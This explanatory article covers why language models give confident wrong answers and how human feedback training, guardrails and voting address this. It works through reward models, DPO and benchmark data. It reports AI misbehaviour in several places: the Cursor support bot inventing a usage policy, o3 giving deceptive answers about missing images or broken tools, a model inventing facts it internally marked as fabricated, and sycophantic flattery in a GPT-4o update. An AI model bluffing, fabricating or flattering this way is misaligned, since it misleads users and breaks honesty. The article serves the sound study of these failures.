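# Human feedback training, guardrails and model voting as remedies for unreliable language model answers

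## Why language models give wrong answers with confidence

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone types a question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model writes the text that follows. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to sound just as confident, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little way to tell which are wrong. Developers rely on three main remedies. Human feedback training adjusts the model so that it produces answers people rate higher. Guardrails are checks outside the model that inspect what goes in or comes out. Model voting takes a vote among several answers, which may come from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Critics object that these remedies correct the output without removing the cause of the errors.

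### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. It runs the model again on the longer text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

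Because a language model picks each token by a random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The answers vary more when the probability is spread over many continuations than when it is concentrated on one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A developer can remove most of the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but then the model just repeats one of its guesses.

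Answers can also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the 22 questions they analysed were accurate, and only a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent. Sampling is one possible cause, but companies also update their products, and chatbots may draw on fresh search results.

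The sampling procedure doesn't tie the wording of an answer to its odds of being right. A date comes out in the same grammar whether the model gave it 99% of the probability or spread the probability almost evenly over the calendar. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier research that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity, but this uncertainty often doesn't appear in the answer.

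### Accuracy and reliability

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are hallucinations. The model could instead have abstained, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know." Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions a system answers.

Suppose two models with the same knowledge each get 100 questions, 70 of which they can answer. The cautious model abstains on the other 30, while the bold one guesses and gets 6 right by luck. The bold model has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 76% against 70%. But it also gives 24 wrong answers that look no different from the correct ones, so a user who picks one of its answers has roughly a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. Reliability is how far someone can trust an answer that the system delivers. The cautious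 model is far more reliable, but its coverage is only 70%.

### How the first stage of training produces errors

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to an enormous body of text so that the probabilities it computes match that text as closely as possible. In post-training, they use methods such as human feedback to turn the model into a usable assistant.

An obvious explanation for false answers is that the training text contains falsehoods. Models do repeat those. The main result of Kalai and colleagues, though, is that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Their argument goes by way of an easier task. Suppose the model only has to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text, and half are random falsehoods of the same form. Any language model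 can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as invalid otherwise. Then

$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ is a calibration gap. It compares two shares, both for statements above the cutoff: how much of the model's probability they hold, and how much of the training text they make up.

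The proof sets the cutoff at 1/|E|. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts many falsehoods, the model writes many. If the judge rejects truths, part of the training text lies below the cutoff, and a well-calibrated model must put about as much of its probability there. True statements can account for little of that probability, because there are few of them and each one below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the test.

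A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining also pushes the gap δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its fit by rescaling its probabilities. And no pattern links a name to a date, so a model whose training text never gave the date can't tell right dates from wrong ones better than chance. Together, these conditions mean the model must make errors. To estimate how many, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

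The bound applies only to models that fit their training text well. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never err, nor would one that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and abstained on everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is unavoidable, although other theorists have offered proofs of it. Some errors also have a simpler cause. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The related model R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. A better model fixes that kind of mistake, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday.

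### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit the gaps that pretraining leaves in its knowledge, but it has only partly done so. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare and tune their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations.

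If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. At 60% confidence, a guess gains 0.6 points on average under the old rule but loses 0.6 under the new one. At 80% it still gains 0.2, so the model should answer. For any confidence threshold *t*, the penalty that makes *t* the break-even point is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which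 looks like a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) The new rule also reverses the ranking of the two imaginary models, because the bold one drops from 76 points to 4 while the cautious one stays at 70.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the mainstream benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. They argue that adding more specialist hallucination tests would not be enough while the leaderboards that developers care about still reward bluffing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, describes the same incentive but makes an exception for coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful, whereas a made-up fact helps nobody.

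The arithmetic is indisputable, but Kalai and colleagues only infer from the incentives that grading is why hallucination persists. They did not train one model under both scoring rules and compare the results, though work on training that rewards abstention comes closer to such a test.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis itself, does penalize wrong answers. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and only a specialist would be likely to know the answers. The models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. A separate model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

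The headline figure, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. It divides the incorrect answers by all the questions that the model did not get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partly correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers are false.

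In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Carbon ran at high effort.

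The company also publishes an index, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and Argon 48%. For Opus 5.5, an index of 48 and a rate of 50% imply that it gets about 65% right. The remaining figures come from subtraction, and the results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong |
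|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The ranking of the three models depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers, but about one in five of its definite answers is wrong. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, as in the company's index, Carbon leads with 54, against 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Argon. With a penalty of nine points, Argon would beat Carbon by roughly 29 to 16.

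Guessing has not declined steadily from one release to the next. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the company revised the question set, removing questions that had become too easy or were public and repairing ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate was almost unchanged on the new version, at 50%, but the rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, rose to 59%. Rates among leading models of the same season ranged from 4% to 59%, so much of the guessing seems to depend on how a developer trains the model rather than being fixed by the technology.

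These figures measure recall without any help, but models also make mistakes when they are given the facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Models made many of these errors even though they stated the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

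The same researchers tested everyday choices. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car must be there to be washed. On 500 questions about ordinary life, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association in the training text (short distance, so walk) outweighs the detail that matters. They inferred this from the answers and did not observe it inside the models. If they are right, a penalty for guessing will do less to reduce such errors, because the errors don't come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

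### From a real support desk to the refund example

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor from the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between machines. One user wrote to customer support and received a reply from an AI system under the name "Sam". According to the reply, the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quoted it, but Cursor had no such rule.

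The co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit: "We have no such policy." The logouts apparently came from a software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes reporting by The Register. Anysphere fixed the fault, refunded the developer who had raised the matter and began labelling AI-written support emails. By then some customers had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions (AI Incident Database, *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*). Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, presented the episode as a warning to companies that want to replace workers with automation. The error was ordinary. A customer wanted a reason, the company had not yet found the real one, and the system supplied a plausible one. Anysphere would have lost very little if the system had declined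 to answer and passed the customer to an employee.

A simpler, made-up case shows where the remedies would act. A shop allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer asks its chatbot whether they can get a refund on an item bought 40 days ago. The right answer is no, and the chatbot has the policy in its prompt. Suppose the model answers correctly in seven runs out of ten, and in the other three says the customer can still get a refund.

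Human feedback training happens before the customer asks a question. People compare pairs of answers to many questions, some similar to this one, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. If they check the policy and prefer the correct refusal, its probability might rise from seven in ten to nine in ten. If they prefer the friendlier reply, the probability of the correct refusal falls.

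A guardrail acts once the model has drafted its reply. One common type, the grounding check, tests whether a given source text supports the answer. Here it would compare the promise of a refund with the 30-day policy and find no support. The system could block the draft, correct it or pass the customer to an employee. The guardrail doesn't change the model, so the next customer's draft still has a three in ten chance of being wrong. Each blocked or escalated reply also lowers coverage.

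To take a vote, the shop runs the model five times on the same question, or runs five different models once each, and sends the customer the answer that most of the runs give. The majority will usually be right if the model is correct in seven runs out of ten. But if the model misreads the policy in seven runs out of ten, the customer is more likely to get the wrong answer from a vote than from a single run.

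## How training on human feedback changes a model's answers

A newly pretrained language model continues text. After a customer's question about a refund, a likely continuation is another customer's question, because web pages often list questions one after another. Human feedback training teaches the model to answer instead, and it can also make the answers more or less accurate. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Later systems use variations of the steps in that paper.

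### Example answers, comparisons and the reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They first wrote example answers to prompts, some their own and some from users of OpenAI's developer platform. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts to predict the example answers token by token. The task is the same as in pretraining, but with much less text, of higher quality. After this training, the model answers a question instead of continuing with more questions.

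Judging answers is quicker than writing good ones, so the contractors ranked between four and nine model-generated answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with human choices, it relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

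$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers to it, and *r* is the reward. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance.

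Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

θ stands for the parameters, *y*_w for the answer the rater preferred, *y*_l for the one the rater rejected, and 𝔼 for the average over all comparisons. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a lead of 2, that comparison adds only 0.13 to the average. If it gives the rejected answer the same lead, the comparison adds 2.13.

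In the refund example, suppose four out of five raters prefer the correct refusal to the friendly promise of a refund. The loss is lowest when the formula also yields 80%, which requires the correct answer's reward to be higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so the wrong answer can have any reward, such as 0, which would give the correct one 1.39.

Raters often disagree. Pairs of OpenAI's contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied their training data and 70% of those made by other contractors, which is about as well as one contractor's choice predicted another's. But a reward model that learns to predict raters' choices also learns the mistakes they share.

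### Training against the reward

In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. The aim is to find the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \right]$$

π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model under training gives answer *y* to question *x*. π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability at the starting point, which is the model trained on example answers. The average runs over the questions and over the answers that π itself generates. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and λ sets its size. Without it, the training could wander off to strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is a reliable guide only to answers resembling those the raters saw.

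Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. An algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the parameters in small steps so that answers with better scores than expected became more likely. The researchers also mixed in some pretraining text, because the model otherwise got worse at certain standard tests of reading and translation.

Leaving that extra ingredient aside, the problem has an exact solution:

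$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/λ), and dividing by *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take a single question and drop *x* from the notation. The solution can be rearranged to give *r*(*y*) = λ log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + λ log *Z*. Putting that into the objective gives

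$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \lambda\log Z \;-\; \lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

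In the refund example the model starts at 70% for the correct refusal and 30% for the false promise. With λ = 1, the correct answer's weight is 0.7 × exp(1.39), or 2.8, and the wrong answer's weight stays at 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 3.1, gives 90% and 10%. A smaller λ lets the reward pull harder:

| λ | Factor for the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 82% |
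| 1 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 97% |

Although most of the raters were right, the model still makes the false promise in one run out of ten with λ = 1. This is the result the training should produce, because always giving the correct answer would lower the objective. The average reward would rise from 1.25 to 1.39, but the penalty would rise from 0.12 to 0.36. A developer who lowers λ to remove the remaining errors loses some protection against flaws in the reward model.

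Because the solution multiplies starting probabilities, it favours answers that the model already gives fairly often. Suppose the right answer turns up once in a million runs, and the same wrong answer turns up in all the others. With λ = 1, the right answer's reward would have to be almost 14 higher for the two to become equally likely. This reweighting can't identify the right date for a stranger's birthday, but it can make "I don't know" more likely if raters reward that answer.

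The formula treats every question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all its answers. Training it on one shop's refund policy therefore also shifts its answers about other shops and other policies. Developers rely on this because they can't collect comparisons for every question a customer might ask. But it also means the exact solution is only a guide to what PPO produces.

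### Other ways to supply the signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford proposed in 2023, keeps the human comparisons but does without a separate reward model. It runs the solution backwards: the change in an answer's probability, relative to the starting point, stands in for its reward. The unknown *Z* is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that the language model can be trained on directly:

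$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The refund example gives the same result. When the correct answer has gone from 70% to 90% and the wrong one from 30% to 10%, the difference inside the brackets is about 1.39 for λ = 1, and σ turns it into 80%, the raters' actual split. DPO is simpler to run because the model doesn't have to generate and score new answers during training. But it learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF scores the model's current answers, including mistakes it has only just started making.

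An AI model can also replace the raters. A developer gives a judge model a written standard and asks which of two answers meets it better, or how well a single answer meets it. The standard may be a general statement of values, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, or a rubric for one task. A rubric for the refund question might give a point for stating the 30-day limit and subtract one for promising a refund. AI judges are fast and cheap, but one that misreads the policy will reward the wrong answer, as a careless person would.

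In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often score a model's answers. It compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models trained this way, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced disorderly text that mixed languages. They solved these problems by training the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and this combination is now the dominant method for training reasoning models.

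A correct proof or a working program earns its reward whether or not anyone likes its style, but few everyday questions have an answer key. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" earns nothing, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The evidence on how this training affects factual accuracy is mixed. Among the studies that Hu, Gu and colleagues review, Yao and colleagues found that training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either step alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on example answers.

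Researchers also disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues found that, given many attempts at each problem, the original model eventually solved as many problems as the trained one, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. In other experiments, trained models found new solutions, particularly when they had first learned the component skills from examples. In many of these studies, training also narrowed the range of answers a model gives, which matters when developers choose an answer by vote.

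Leading developers in 2026 combine several training signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training the model towards the values in its constitution and mentions paid workers who select preferred answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, and training on many examples of how the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for model behaviour, applies to real situations. Neither company publishes its full training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from human comparisons.

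### Early results: InstructGPT and factuality tuning

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly held fewer facts, so a higher preference score does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

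Ouyang and colleagues measured accuracy separately. One test used tasks in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text. Contractors checked each answer for made-up information and found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. The refund question is this kind of task, since the policy is in the prompt. Cutting the rate by about half is a large improvement, but a shop would still need to supervise a chatbot that made things up in one answer out of five.

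The other test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. The paper's introduction states that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT tended to abstain, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

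These results compare the finished InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so they measure the effect of the whole training procedure, not just of the human comparisons. The researchers put helpfulness first in the training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

A year later, Tian and colleagues used preference optimization to improve accuracy alone in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family write several answers to each prompt, which asked for a short biography or for medical information. Software broke the answers into single claims and scored them, either by checking the claims against Wikipedia or by measuring how confident the model was in them. DPO then trained the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair, without any human comparing the answers.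 The rate of factual errors was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The result suggests that RLHF on general preferences had left considerable room to improve accuracy, at least in a small model on two narrow kinds of question.

### Gains the laboratories report in 2025 and 2026

The system cards that developers publish with new models contain more recent measurements, but these compare complete products that may differ in size, pretraining data and search tools as well as in feedback training. The measurements therefore show how much accuracy has changed, but not how much of the change came from human feedback.

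Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on one of the company's tests, twice the rate of its predecessor o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. o3 made more claims overall, so it produced more correct ones and more false ones.

OpenAI made reducing hallucination a focus of GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. A grading model, also with web access, checked the answers for factual errors. The share of claims containing an error was 26% lower for the fast version of GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3. Answers with at least one major error were 44% and 78% less common, respectively. The grader and human checkers agreed on only 75% of claims,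 but when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted an error that the humans missed.

The results are different without web search. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and the card gives the share of them that each model answered correctly and the share it answered incorrectly. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | Right | Wrong | Neither |
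|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The two larger GPT-5 models barely improved on their predecessors here. The small one cut wrong answers from o4-mini's 75 to 26 but got slightly fewer questions right, so nearly all of its improvement came from declining to answer. This makes it far more reliable than o4-mini, but more than half of the answers it gives are still wrong.

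OpenAI also trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't complete a task. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a search tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded honest admissions. On questions about a missing image, o3 had given deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. When browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. The company also rewarded answers that scored low for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

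The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. The model abstained on 53% of these questions, up from 44%. The large gains came on tests that closely resembled the training tasks. This is some of the best evidence that changing what training rewards can change how often a model bluffs, but it also suggests that the effect carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

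Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe less hallucination in some new models and more in others. In June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July it tested Claude Opus 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Accuracy was 11% higher than for Opus 4.8, but the hallucination rate was also 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. Opus 4.8 would be the better choice for a user who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of three times the credit. In September Anthropic reported a similar tradeoff for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

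The Opus 5 card also contains a hint that some of these errors are avoidable. Anthropic took conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model, and used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some of these conversations, the model invented facts while its internal activity represented them as fabricated. In such cases the model had information that could have led it to abstain, but training had not taught it to use that information.

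OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The improvement was greatest when the model had little time to reason. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use.

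## Where human feedback leaves errors in place or adds new ones

Human feedback training worked in the refund example because four out of five raters preferred the correct refusal. They had to know the shop's policy to prefer it for the right reason, but raters can't check everything a model writes.

Suppose instead that the raters haven't seen the policy. They compare a polite refusal with a friendly "yes, of course", and 65% of them prefer the "yes". By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer's reward is then higher by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Suppose also that the model starts out fairly good and gives the wrong answer in only 10% of runs. Training multiplies the odds of that answer, which start at 1 to 9, by exp(0.62/λ):

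| λ | Factor for the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 98% |

With λ = 0.1, the model promises the refund almost every time, although more than a third of the raters preferred the correct answer. This happens without any step of the training malfunctioning. Hiring more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 65% who preferred the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which the usual checks for disagreement between raters then miss.

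Showing raters the policy would help much more. If everyone who reads it picks the refusal and the rest still split 65 to 35 against the refusal, a majority will pick the refusal once about 23% of raters have read the policy.

The damage also depends on how often the model gave the wrong answer before training. If it had done so only once in a thousand runs, training with λ = 0.5 would raise that to about three in a thousand. A behaviour that is very rare before training stays rare after moderate training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases an unwanted behaviour exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward/λ) among the starting model's own answers.

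### Sycophancy

Customers often hint at the answer they want ("I assume I can still return this?"), and a sycophantic model tends to give that answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in the human comparisons used to train such systems. They took pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, described them using 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

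Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, though, and newer work separates the two. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to label how valid users' claims were and how far each answer agreed with them. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

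Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by choosing different raters and giving them different instructions.

Even a modest bias in human feedback matters if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsing replies higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies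 increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others, which were the majority.

However, human comparisons may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On all three sycophancy tests, models trained only on example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

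One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The freshly pretrained models had the highest rates, at 59–78%, and preference optimization lowered the rate for two of the three. These results undercut the common assumption that sycophancy comes mostly from raters. But all three developers used DPO or a similar method on a fixed set of comparisons, so the study didn't test training with a reward model or on votes from a product's users.

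The prompt can also increase inappropriate agreement without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an experiment with one small model, the researchers selected values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. Rubrics that emphasized these values led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down.

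### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on its users' votes. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

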